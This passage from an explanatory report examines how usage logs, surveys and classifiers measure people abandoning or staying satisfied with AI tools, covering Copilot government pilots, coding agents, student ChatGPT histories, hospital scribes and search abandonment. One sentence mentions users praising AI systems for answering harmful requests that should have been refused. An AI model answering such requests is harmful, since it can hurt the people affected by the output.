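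The threshold for staying amounts to using the tool on five of the ten working days in the first two weeks. An engineer who uses it every Friday to tidy up the week's code would count as having left, while one who uses it for the first five days and never again would count as having stayed. The researchers also tried thresholds of 3 and 7 days, but any rule that looks only at the first two weeks will miss people who give up later.

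The researchers also found that engineers who had used either agent merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days than in weeks when they used neither, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These figures don't show that non-users would have gained as much, because the analysis left out people who never used an agent, and engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are easiest to hand over. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation.

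### When the employer ends the licence

The study stopped on 29 April because, shortly afterwards, the company announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. If the study had included those weeks, Claude Code use would have fallen because of company policy, and engineers who had been told to switch would have looked as if they had chosen Copilot CLI.

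Suppose that 1,000 engineers use an agent and 5% of them stop by choice each month. One month, the employer withdraws 800 licences, and 10 of the remaining 200 engineers stop by choice. A developer with only the usage log would see 810 people leave and calculate an abandonment rate of 81%. If the developer also had the licence end dates, it could exclude the 800 and calculate 10 out of 200, or 5%.

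The 800 users who lost their licences are censored, so the 5% abandonment rate is a fair estimate for them only if they resembled the 200 who kept theirs. If the employer let its keenest users keep the agent, the true rate for the whole group was probably higher.

### Students who donated their ChatGPT histories

Logs that include conversation text can also show what happened just before someone's use fell. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the complete account histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university, with 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. ChatGPT was then much less capable than current assistants, so the kinds of mistake it made are mainly of historical interest, but how students reacted to mistakes may have changed less.

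Two researchers sorted 1,882 messages by hand to develop 42 categories, such as code writing, expressions of frustration and apologies by ChatGPT. GPT-4o then sorted the whole collection, and its choices agreed well with those of humans. The researchers used the counts in two models.

The first model predicted how many messages a student would exchange in a week from what had happened the week before. The second, a Cox proportional-hazards model, estimated which factors were associated with a longer or shorter time until the student stopped. In the table of main results, a dash means that the category either had no significant link in the second model or was left out of it.

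| What happened in the conversations | Change in next week's messages | Hazard ratio for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologised | +31 | – |
| The student asked it to apply a theory to a problem | +18 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT gave wrong or inconsistent answers | −9 | 0.01 |
| The student expressed frustration | −12 | – |
| ChatGPT said it could not do something | −12 | 0.03 |
| The student rephrased or corrected a prompt | −13 | – |

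Each number in the middle column is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that event. Rephrasing and frustration preceded weeks of lower use, as a developer would expect if students were tiring of a tool that misunderstood them. Wrong answers also preceded lower use, but in the second model they were associated with a lower risk of stopping altogether. Ammari and colleagues suggest that errors put students off for a while but also led some of them to test and correct the system. One student spent 141 turns trying variations of a line of code to see whether ChatGPT would notice the mistakes.

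To explain the result for apologies, the researchers argue that students value having a failed exchange put right, in addition to getting the corrected answer. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT apologised when students pushed back, and they probably pushed back most while working hard on an assignment that continued into the following week. The researchers acknowledge that a heavy assignment period could produce such a link.

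Their count also treats all apologies alike. In one 91-turn conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing working code, and the student gave up. Making an assistant apologise more often would give a developer no reason to expect more people to return.

### Why a hazard ratio of 0.01 needs caution

The hazard in a given week is the chance that someone who has not yet stopped will stop that week. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If 10% of the remaining students in one group stop each week, about 35% are left after ten weeks. In a second group with a hazard ratio of 0.5 relative to the first, about 5% stop each week and about 60% are left after ten weeks.

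If 10% of the first group stopped using ChatGPT each week, a hazard ratio of 0.01 would mean that only about 0.1% of the second group did. After a year, 95% of the second group would still be using it, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 of the first. It is hard to believe that getting wrong answers has such a large effect. The estimated ratio was the same for asking for help with job applications.

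Such extreme values are common when a model has too little data. This one had 23 predictors and 36 students, fewer than two per predictor, whereas a common rule of thumb is to have about ten people who stopped for each predictor. If only the three students with the longest histories happened to ask about cover letters, the model could estimate that asking about them almost eliminates the risk of leaving.

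More seriously, nobody observed any of these students stop. Ammari and colleagues treated the last message in each donated history as the point when the student left, although the history had to end when the student donated it. Twelve students joined the study in October 2023 and 24 in January 2024, and any who used ChatGPT until the day they donated were counted as having left, even if they kept using it afterwards. Treating such students as censored would have been better, but it might have left hardly any departures to analyse.

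The predictors may also have been totals over each student's whole history. If so, students who stayed longer would have accumulated more wrong answers, and wrong answers would seem to protect against leaving. The researchers say that the ratios describe the donated records and should not be used as forecasts. The study therefore gives developers no good reason to think errors are harmless.

### Errors on a first visit

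A much larger set of logs suggests the opposite. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analysed more than 200,000 queries to two tools from the Allen Institute for AI, one that finds scientific papers and one that writes reports about them. Only 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt worked.

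These were "catastrophic errors", which probably put people off more than the wrong answers that the students argued with. The students had also already found uses for ChatGPT, while a first-time visitor has little reason to keep trying. Some of the gap may have other causes. For example, people with unusual requests may have been both more likely to trigger an error and less likely to need the tool again.

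Errors can make the users who run into them much more likely to leave and still account for few departures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 first-time users run into an error and 45 of them don't return, while 447 of the other 950 don't return either. Errors would precede only 9% of the departures, and preventing all of them would bring back about 20 more people if those 50 users then returned at the same rate as the others.

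The log contains little information about the 447. Haddad and colleagues had an AI model judge the quality of the reports, and 62% of people returned after a high-quality report, compared with 55% after a low-quality one. Quality seems to matter, but many people did not return after good reports, and some of them had presumably found what they were looking for.

People rated fewer than 2% of the reports, and clicking through to a paper generally predicted return better than a rating did. But clicks on papers in the paper finder fell by 24% between a user's first query and their fourth. The researchers think that experienced users could get what they needed from the list of results. A developer who measured satisfaction by clicks might have thought these users were losing interest.

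### Growth figures that can hide departures

Companies publish how many people use a system more often than how many stop. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. This is strong evidence of demand, but the number of active users can rise this fast even while many people stop using the system.

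The study also reports that 17.3% of users with organisational accounts, and fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts, had used Codex in the previous 28 days. These percentages are of people who had used Codex or ChatGPT in that time, so they exclude anyone who had abandoned both.

Covering both ChatGPT and Codex helps distinguish users who stop using AI from those who switch products. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that the two systems generated for OpenAI's staff. The staff had moved to Codex, but someone who looked only at ChatGPT's log might have concluded that they were giving up on AI.

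Agents also make it harder to judge use by counting days. In May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users made at least one request that an automated classifier estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Someone who hands over one such task a week is getting a lot out of the agent, but the rule in the Microsoft study would count them as having abandoned it.

Studies that sample conversations can't follow individuals. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of conversations with M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace assistant, and found that the share of requests seeking information fell by 5% between June and September 2025. The share would fall by about that much if users made the same 30 information requests while their total requests rose from 100 to 105. The researchers also note that the share can fall without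 anyone seeking less information, and their data can't show whether anyone had started to avoid the assistant for this task.

Even a study that directly measures whether users return can be hard to interpret. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on an assistant that answers questions about sports data, reports that an improved version had 2.39 times the seven-day retention of the old one. The developers withheld the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 1% to 2.4% or from 30% to 72%. They also measured the old version in July and the new one in October, when fans may have had more reason to ask questions.

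### Low return without a poor fit

Some systems meet a need that rarely recurs. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a voice tool that managers use to rehearse difficult conversations with their staff. More than 40,000 managers at one organisation used it over six months, and 22% returned. Use rose to four times its average in the two weeks before staff review deadlines.

The paper takes the return rate, together with a typical session of just over two minutes, as a sign that managers engaged seriously with the tool, but the log doesn't show whether they did. A manager with one awkward review to prepare for may have got all the help they needed in one session, while another may have found the tool useless and left. Their logs would look the same, at least until the next round of reviews, when the first manager would have a reason to come back.

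A log can also record someone as leaving when they have only moved to another part of the same product. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) describes a creative assistant that let people find an image or template by chatting and export it after leaving the chat. The log started a new session at that point, so these people counted towards an abandonment rate of 59.5%, even though they had used what the assistant found.

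### Scribes in hospitals and clinics

Hospitals are a good place to study non-use because they know which clinicians have access to a tool and how many notes they write. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall et al., 2025) describes what happened when Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI scribe in January 2025. The scribe records visits and drafts notes.

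By the end of March, 1,223 clinicians had used the scribe, and about half of those with access had never tried it. Of those who had tried it, 1,032 had used it in the previous 30 days and 191 (16%) had not. Some of the 191 may not have seen many patients, since many of the centre's doctors spend only a minority of their time in clinics. The scribe contributed to 20.1% of visit notes in the last week of March.

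Clinicians can also use a scribe regularly and avoid it for particular patients. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers another scribe, used in 14 American emergency departments. Of 329 clinicians, 166 used it, but it contributed to only 8.6% of all notes. In the study's comparison of visits with and without the scribe, clinicians used it in about 16% of visits overall but only 9% of those in which the patient needed immediate care.

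The log doesn't show the reason for that difference. Clinicians may have had no time to start a recording in an emergency, or the patients may have been too ill to talk, which would leave the scribe little to record. A quicker way to start recording might help with the first problem, but in the second case clinicians would have been right to leave the scribe off.

Vanderbilt hospital staff learned from feedback, surveys and clinic visits why people did not use the AI scribe or used it only partly. People who had never tried it mentioned that it did not work on Android phones, that they had not heard of it or that they had no time to set it up. Some were already happy with the way they worked, and others were reluctant to use AI for notes. People who had stopped or used it only partly mostly said that the drafts were wordy, inaccurate or in the wrong style, that correcting them took longer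 than their usual method, or that the scribe could not handle complicated patients.

Most of the second group's reasons describe misfit, unlike most of the first group's. Wright and colleagues don't say how many people gave each reason, so it is unclear which was most common. They also sent their survey only to clinicians who had used the scribe, and 22% replied. For most of the clinicians who had stopped, the hospital had a record of when they last used the scribe but not of why they stopped.

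## Workplace pilots that recorded both satisfaction and use

Vanderbilt's hospital surveyed only clinicians who had used its AI scribe, so nobody can compare its survey with its usage log for everyone who had access. In a better test, an employer would hand out a known number of licences, log their use and survey every licence holder, including those who never open the tool. A few governments came close to this in their trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

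The pilots described here ran between September 2023 and March 2025, when Copilot was new and changing quickly. Microsoft released 60 updates during the Australian government's trial, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix B*. Assistants are far more capable now, so the rates of use and some of the complaints are out of date. The gap between survey answers and usage logs depends more on who responds to the surveys, which has probably changed less.

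### Two records from one department

The UK Department for Business and Trade asked its Copilot licence holders to fill in a diary for one week in November 2024, whether or not they had used the tool. The diary's three spreadsheets covered the person, each task they had done with Copilot that week, and the pilot as a whole. Volunteers had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence, but only 312 people returned a diary, and 300 of them let the department analyse it, a response rate of 32%.

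The counts below are calculated from the department's percentages.

| Overall satisfaction with Copilot | People | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or very satisfied | 215 | 71.7% |
| Neither satisfied nor dissatisfied | 25 | 8.3% |
| Dissatisfied or very dissatisfied | 2 | 0.7% |
| Did not use Copilot | 2 | 0.7% |
| Left the question blank | 56 | 18.7% |

Of the 242 people who gave a rating, 89% were satisfied. Two people were dissatisfied and two said they had not used Copilot, although nine said they had not used it when answering a different question.

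Microsoft's log is less favourable. It shows that 64% of licence holders were active in an average week and 30% on an average working day. For every 100 licence holders, that is about 150 days of use in a working week, spread across 64 people, or an average of about 2.3 days each. Users averaged 72 actions over the pilot, or 1.14 per working day.

Some diary questions picked up doubts that the overall satisfaction question missed. Of the 244 people who said how likely they were to recommend Copilot to a colleague, 18% (about 44 people) gave a score between 0 and 6. Some of them were probably lukewarm rather than unhappy, but only two people had said they were dissatisfied overall. People were also dissatisfied with Copilot in 23% of slide-making tasks and 36% of scheduling tasks, though they recorded only 14 scheduling tasks.

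For data analysis, the log seems to fit what researchers observed better than what people wrote in their diaries. In the diaries, people were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74% of data analysis tasks and estimated that it saved them more than half an hour per task. The evaluators then watched three people with Copilot and three without it analyse a spreadsheet. Those with Copilot took longer (25 minutes against 20.5) and scored lower for accuracy (1.5 against 2.7 out of 5). The log shows that on any one day, no more than 7% of licence holders used Copilot in Excel. This is weak evidence, because the test had six participants and the department didn't know how many of its staff used Excel.

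### How low could satisfaction have been?

Volunteers held about 70% of the Copilot licences but returned 82% of the diaries. People who got a licence by random selection, without asking for one, were about half as likely to return a diary (roughly 54 of 300, or 18%) as volunteers were (roughly 246 of 700, or 35%). The department nevertheless concluded that the people who returned diaries were representative of its staff.

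The evaluators found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen respondents, so they did not weight the results. This is the best evidence that the survey was not badly skewed, because volunteers were presumably keener on AI and might have given higher ratings. But the randomly chosen group had only 54 respondents, some of whom may have left the question blank, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. About 246 of the 300 people chosen at random did not reply, and those who did may have been the keenest.

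Another approach is to assume nothing about the people who did not answer and calculate the lowest and highest satisfaction consistent with the answers received.

1. Of the 1,000 licence holders, 215 said they were satisfied.
2. Another 29 gave some other answer (25 neutral, 2 dissatisfied and 2 who had not used Copilot).
3. That leaves 1,000 − 215 − 29 = 756 people whose opinion is unknown. They include 688 who returned no diary, 12 who refused consent and 56 who left the question blank.
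4. If none of the 756 were satisfied, the true figure is 215 ÷ 1,000, or about 22%.
5. If all of them were satisfied, it is (215 + 756) ÷ 1,000, or about 97%.

The range is so wide because the department doesn't know what three-quarters of its licence holders thought. Neither end is plausible, but the calculation can show what would overturn a conclusion. Overall satisfaction would be below half only if fewer than 285 of the 756 licence holders who gave no rating (38%) were satisfied, compared with 89% of those who gave one.

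The Swiss hospital surveys suggest how large the gap might be. Their most satisfied patients were about 3.5 times as likely to reply as those with middling scores. If satisfied staff were also 3.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the 215 satisfied answers would represent as many people as 61 answers from the rest. The true satisfaction rate would then be 61 ÷ (61 + 29), or about 68%, so most licence holders would still be satisfied with Copilot even with a bias this strong.

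The log could have narrowed the range if the evaluators had been able to compare usage between people who replied and people who didn't, but Microsoft's dashboard gave them no data on individuals. A rough check is inconclusive because the department doesn't explain what counts as an action. The 300 people recorded 1,424 tasks in their diaries, or 4.7 each, while the average user took 5.7 actions in a working week. The people who replied were much heavier users than average if a typical task took two prompts, but slightly lighter users if it took one.

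### What an inactive week means

The department did not adjust its figures for leave, sickness or part-time work, so some of the 36% of licence holders who were inactive in an average week were presumably away from work. If 10% of licence holders were away for the whole of a given week, the 64% who used Copilot would be 71% of those at work. At most 32% of licence holders never used Copilot, since 68% were active in the busiest week, but it is also possible that everyone used it about two weeks in three.

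Some people who hardly use an assistant still value it. Staff at another British department told interviewers that they forgot Copilot was there or had no time to experiment with it. One, whose days were "frantic", said they would still be "gutted" to lose it. Occasional use can also be worth the money. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official would cover the cost of a licence by moving about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work.

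The log raises doubts about the finding from the Department for Business and Trade's interviews that people tended to use Copilot more as the pilot went on, even if they had been sceptical at first. The busiest day in the log was 8 October, when half of the licence holders used it, and the busiest week began on 13 October. The interviewees may have been doing more with Copilot on days when they would have used it anyway. Otherwise, other people must have been using it less as the interviewees used it more. The evaluators chose interviewees from people who had returned diaries, so they were unlikely to hear from many who had lost interest.

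### Other government pilots

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes the larger trial that included the department's pilot. Twelve public bodies gave out 20,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, and 7,115 people answered a survey near the end. They gave Copilot an average satisfaction score of 7.7 out of 10, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it.

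In the log, about 80% of licence holders were active, compared with the Department for Business and Trade's figures of 64% and 30% for the same product in the same months. The log's definition of an active user was anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the previous 30 days, so someone who tried it once on 1 November still counted as active at the end of the month. The department may have differed from the others, but much of the gap probably comes from the length of the period over which use was measured.

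In the survey, 82% of respondents said they used Copilot at least several times a week, whereas at the Department for Business and Trade only 64% of licence holders used it at least once in an average week. Other departments may have used it more. If they didn't, the respondents were heavier users than their colleagues or overestimated how often they used it.

Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders in the log had not used it in the past 30 days. Both figures can be right even if everybody answered honestly, because a question about whether people have ever used a tool counts those who abandoned it as users.

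Logs can have missing data too. The Government Digital Service had usage data for only 14,500 of the 20,000 licence holders. If 80% of those 14,500 (11,600 people) were active, the share of all licence holders who were active could be from 58% to 86%. The missing usage data is less worrying than missing survey answers if departments just couldn't supply it, since that would have little to do with whether their staff liked Copilot.

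The overall figure also didn't reflect some partial non-use. It stayed at around 80% from the end of October, but use in Outlook fell by 10% from its peak and use in Word by 5%. Some people may have held back because the trial was temporary and they had little reason to learn a tool they expected to lose at Christmas. A pilot may therefore show more non-use than a permanent rollout would.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) was published more recently, but it covers a trial that ended in March 2025. The department gave 3,549 licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, mostly first come, first served, and 1,716 licence holders (48%) answered the survey. Of respondents, about 95% were very or somewhat satisfied, and 65% said they used Copilot every day. By the same worst-case method, between 46% and 98% of all licence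 holders were satisfied. This range is much narrower because the response rate was higher.

The evaluators had no log to check these answers against. They warn that people may have exaggerated the time they saved because they wanted to keep their licences. People who had stopped using Copilot lacked that motive, but they had less reason to reply.

The department also surveyed 2,535 "non-users", who were staff without a Copilot licence. The evaluators used them as a comparison group and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Because these staff had no access to Copilot, their responses are not evidence of why people with access didn't use it.

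Australia's main Copilot trial ran in the first half of 2024 and involved nearly 5,765 licences across 56 agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. Survey responses fell from 1,556 before people started using it to 1,159 during the trial and 831 at the end, about 14% of licences. The agency attributes the last fall to survey fatigue and a shorter deadline. That is reasonable because many agencies were running their own surveys at the same time, but people losing interest in Copilot would have produced the same pattern.

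In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 86% of those who answered the final survey wanted to keep Copilot, though only about a third used it every day. Just 1% said they had not used it at all, and 21% used it a few times a month. Some in this last group said they had stopped using Copilot because it made a poor first impression or because checking its work took longer than doing the task themselves, but they appear in the results as light users.

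The Australian Treasury's own evaluation of 218 staff, which ran from May to August 2024, came closest to finding out what had happened to people who did not reply. Only 2% of the 136 people who answered the final survey had never used Copilot. But the evaluators suspected that people who found it unhelpful or did not use it were less likely to answer, and trial coordinators and participants reported that people who had a bad experience had stopped engaging with the trial and with messages about it. There is no count of these people. The Treasury calculated its response rate from 232 people, so if none of the 96 who did not answer had ever used Copilot, 43% of the 232 would have been never-users.

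| Pilot | Licences | Answered the final or only survey | Satisfaction | Respondents who had never used it | Logged use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | 32% | 72% satisfied | 1% or 3%, depending on the question | 64% in an average week |
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 36% | 7.7 out of 10 | 2% | About 80% in 30 days |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 48% | 95% satisfied | – | No log |
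| Digital Transformation Agency | About 5,765 | 14% | 86% want to keep it | 1% | No log |
| Australian Treasury | 218 | 59% | – | 2% | No log |

### Licences given out at random in 66 firms

In all four surveys that asked, between 1% and 3% of people said they had never used Copilot. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, based on logs from a large trial. Half of the 7,137 workers, at 66 large firms, were randomly given Copilot, and 10% of those who got it never used it in up to 24 weeks.

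Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, and they did not survey the workers about their satisfaction. Their log did track individual workers, unlike the British department's. Random selection also meant that the keenest workers in the trial were no more likely than others to get a licence. But each firm chose which workers to enter, and some may have picked people who were likely to take to Copilot.

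Weekly use of Copilot peaked at 55% of workers just after they got access and settled at about 37% in the last two months. Dillon and colleagues attribute the early peak to curiosity and introductory training. The average worker used Copilot in 41% of the weeks, and only 1.6% of workers used it every week. So most of the people inactive in a typical week had used it at some point, and many would use it again. The same is probably true of the 36% at the Department for Business and Trade, though its staff did different work and had a shorter pilot.

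The researchers could not see whether workers used other AI tools, so some of the people who stopped using Copilot may have switched to ChatGPT.

The average worker used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. To see what was associated with differences in use, the researchers calculated how much of the variation between workers they could predict from one kind of information at a time. A value of 100% would mean predicting every worker's use exactly.

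| What the researchers knew about the worker | Variation in use it explained |
|---|---|
| Which firm they worked for | 25.6% |
| Their own use of email, meetings and documents before the trial | 11.8% |
| Their industry | 4.5% |

Every firm had the same product, so Copilot's quality alone can't explain the gap between 6.3% and 75%. High non-use at one customer is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the product. A developer that saw only the firm at 6.3% might conclude that the assistant had failed and start redesigning it, even though it was in use most weeks elsewhere. Firms may have differed in how much training they gave or in how managers encouraged the use of Copilot, but the researchers had no data on either, and they stress that their figures don't show causes.

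The differences between firms may still reflect misfit, since a tool can suit the work at one firm and not at another. The researchers measured workers' habits only through counts of activities such as emails and meetings, so a firm whose staff draft contracts could look much like one whose staff draft adverts. An employer's computer systems can also make a tool a poor fit. At the Australian Treasury, Copilot could not work across several Microsoft programs or handle PDFs, probably because of the department's security settings. Staff who stopped using Copilot for this reason were responding to a real misfit, but Microsoft could not have fixed it alone.

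The firm, the worker's earlier habits and the share of colleagues with licences together explained only about 29% of the variation in use. Much of the rest is between colleagues at the same firm. These differences are more useful for judging the product because company-wide training and rules can't explain them. If lawyers at most firms go without using the assistant more often than accountants at the same firms, it probably suits legal work badly, whatever the average use at each firm.

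The British pilot suggests this would be worth checking. Its interviewees thought Copilot was less suited to legal and policy work, because the wording there has to be exact, than to human resources or communications. But the evaluators interviewed nobody in a legal role, partly because the people they approached did not respond.

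## Studies that checked whether people left satisfied

The workplace pilots showed how many people were not using Copilot, but rarely whether those people had already got what they wanted. Researchers have studied that question more closely at the end of single sessions, such as a search, a customer-service chat or a conversation with an AI. People end sessions far more often than they give up products, and a researcher can ask about a session straight away.

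### Searches that end without a click

Search companies used to treat a search without a click as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) defined good abandonment as a search in which the results page meets the user's need, so they have no reason to click or search again. For example, someone who looks up the weather in New York can read the forecast at the top of the page without clicking.

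Researchers at Google sampled searches from 2008 that users had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They had no way to ask the users, so they judged the searches themselves. In the United States, they judged that an ideal results page could have met the user's need in 54.8% of abandoned phone searches and 31.8% of abandoned computer searches. Among such searches across the United States, Japan and China, the pages Google actually returned clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of those on phones and 56% of those on computers. One search they counted as a failure was for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York, which the results page could have answered in a single line but didn't.

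These labels show that a page contained an answer, but the user may have missed it or not believed it. The estimates also include doubtful cases, so they are upper bounds.

### One detection method, step by step

In *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues tried to build a program that could tell good abandonment from bad in phone searches.

1. To get labels, they gave 60 people five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a match score. People rated their satisfaction with each task from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as satisfied. A task often took several searches, so they labelled the last search in a satisfied task as satisfied and every other search as dissatisfied. This gave 148 satisfied and 313 dissatisfied searches without a click.
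2. For each search, they collected signals (features) from the phone, including how far the person swiped, how long each part of the page was visible and whether the person rephrased the search. They estimated reading time by multiplying the time an answer was visible by the share of the screen it filled. An answer that filled 40% of the screen for ten seconds and 10% for five seconds would score 4.5 seconds.
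3. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each of its 300 trees learned from a different random sample of the labelled searches and chose from a few randomly picked signals at each branch. The trees' combined verdict decided the label.
4. They trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the searches, tested it on the remaining tenth, and rotated the tenths until they had tested every search.

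The classifier was right 75% of the time. The counts below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Label from the person's rating | Classifier predicted satisfied | Classifier predicted dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (148) | 115 | 33 |
| Dissatisfied (313) | 81 | 232 |

The signals raised accuracy by seven percentage points over the 68% that a program would get by calling every search dissatisfied. Of the searches the classifier called satisfied, 41% were not. People who swiped more tended to be less satisfied, and those who spent longer on an answer tended to be slightly more satisfied. Total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction.

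Even the 75% may overstate how well the method works. The 461 searches came from at most 274 tasks, so at least 187 of them came before another search in the same task. The labelling rule marked all of these as dissatisfied, and one of the classifier's signals was whether the person had rephrased the search. Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from reproducing the labelling rule. Li and colleagues would not have counted these searches as abandoned.

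Nobody knows how well the classifier would do on only the searches after which people stopped. People ended 194 of the 274 tasks satisfied, so a program that labeled every final exit as satisfied would have been right 71% of the time. But the tasks were easy, and participants were told to stop once they found the answer.

Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 3,489 real searches from a phone assistant. Online judges looked at a screenshot and the searches before and after, then guessed whether each user was satisfied. The method matched their guesses 68% of the time, compared with 55% for calling every user dissatisfied.

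Adding signals that the search engine controls, such as whether the page showed a weather box, raised accuracy to 78% on the first set of searches and 70% on the second. The researchers left these signals out of their main model because a search engine tuned to score well might end up showing weather boxes to people who didn't want them. Similarly, if a developer counted its AI assistant's cheerful closing remarks as a sign of success, the developer could raise the score by making the assistant more cheerful.

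### Customers who leave a chat without saying so

In customer-service chats, a company may not know whether it served the customer. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) examines chats with human staff in which customers can type their question while waiting. Silent abandonment means leaving the queue without closing the chat, so the system later assigns the absent customer to an agent. A customer who reads the agent's answer and doesn't reply leaves the same kind of record, with one question and no further messages from the customer. According to the researchers, companies count both as served, which makes their service look better than it is.

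Across 17 companies, these ambiguous chats made up 3% to 70% of conversations, averaging 22%. The paper's abstract gives this range as the rate of silent abandonment, but according to the main text it is only an upper bound, since some of the customers got their answer.

To find out how many customers had left, the researchers read 650 ambiguous chats from an American telecoms company and labelled 308 as silent abandonment and 342 as served. They trained a classifier on the most informative words in the chats, the customer's waiting time and the time the agent spent. It caught 85% of the silent abandonments but wrongly flagged 24% of the served customers.

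In the company's 2017 sample, 24.4% of chats were ambiguous, and the classifier labelled 51.8% of those as silent abandonment, which is 12.6% of all conversations. Only 5.1% of customers had abandoned the queue by closing the chat, so the company was missing about 71% of its abandonments.

The classifier's mistakes inflate this estimate a little. If the true share of silent abandonment among ambiguous chats is x, the classifier flags 0.85x + 0.24(1 − x) of them. Setting this equal to 0.518 gives x = 0.46, close to the 47% the researchers found by hand. Silent abandonment would then be about 11% of all conversations and 69% of abandonments, so the main finding still holds.

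Agents typically sent an absent customer a couple of messages, at least ten minutes apart, and the chat stayed open until someone or the system closed it. These chats each took up one of an agent's slots for about 134 minutes on average. Castellanos and colleagues calculate that they used 15.3% of the staff's capacity to handle several customers at once, which at an average salary of $35,664 comes to $5,457 per agent a year. This is probably too high, because an absent customer needs little attention. Only 3.2% of agents' messages went to absent customers, and 3.2% of the salary is about $1,100. The real cost depends on how many other customers had to wait because those slots were taken.

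### Reading satisfaction from AI conversations

People usually leave AI chats silently too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found a farewell in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections of chatbot logs. Yet *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding the causes of AI agents' failures, lists an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs-down. The evidence from search suggests that a rule like this will send many satisfied users' sessions for investigation.

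Some conversations contain no evidence of how things turned out. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an AI for buying advice. In 49, the user sent no relevant message afterwards, and the researchers could not tell in any of the 67 whether the person bought anything.

A common alternative is to look for dissatisfaction in the user's next message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came just after such a reply. Each detector's score was its precision (the share of flagged messages that followed a bad reply), averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best detector scored 33.2%, while random flagging would score 17.8%.

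The same model scored 32.0% when it saw only ChatGPT's reply, so the users' reactions added almost nothing. Some reactions were hard to interpret. One dissatisfied user wrote only "SHORTER", and GPT-5.1 classified a satisfied programmer as dissatisfied because they had moved on to another piece of code.

Other studies look for any comment on the previous answer, whether praise or complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that an automatic detector using GPT-4o-mini caught 36% of such messages, and 39% of those it flagged were not feedback. A newer model would probably do better, but the feedback would still need interpreting, because some users praised the AI for answering harmful requests that it should have refused.

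Detectors are more reliable when they look for specific behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a model labelled messages in which users checked an answer with the assistant or challenged it. A human coder agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. The coder reviewed only messages the model had flagged, so the audit can't be used to estimate how many such messages the model missed. Also, a user who checks an answer may be careful rather than unhappy.

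All these methods need a follow-up message from the user. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the study of Google's coding assistant, about a third of conversations had only one user message, so the researchers had to leave them out. Some of those users had their answer and others had given up, and these methods can't distinguish the two groups.

### How far people agree on the labels

A classifier can't be much better than the labels it learns from. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with kappa, which is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

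*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) compared outside judges' guesses about user satisfaction with the users' own ratings. The data were 30,000 conversations with an Alexa assistant for cooking and DIY, about one in six of which users had rated. Three annotators read 100 of the rated conversations and guessed whether each user was satisfied. The annotators agreed fairly well with each other but poorly with the users, and they gave lower scores on average (2.7 out of 5 against 3.4). They matched the users' verdicts 61% of the time. The sample had 20 conversations at each rating from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as satisfied, so calling every user satisfied would have matched 60% of the time.

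| Who judged what | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' annotators, on whether a message contained feedback | 0.70 |
| Ferreira and colleagues' annotators, on whether users were satisfied | 0.59 |
| Williams and colleagues' online judges, on whether searchers were satisfied | 0.46 |
| Ferreira and colleagues' annotators, compared with the users' own ratings | 0.22 |

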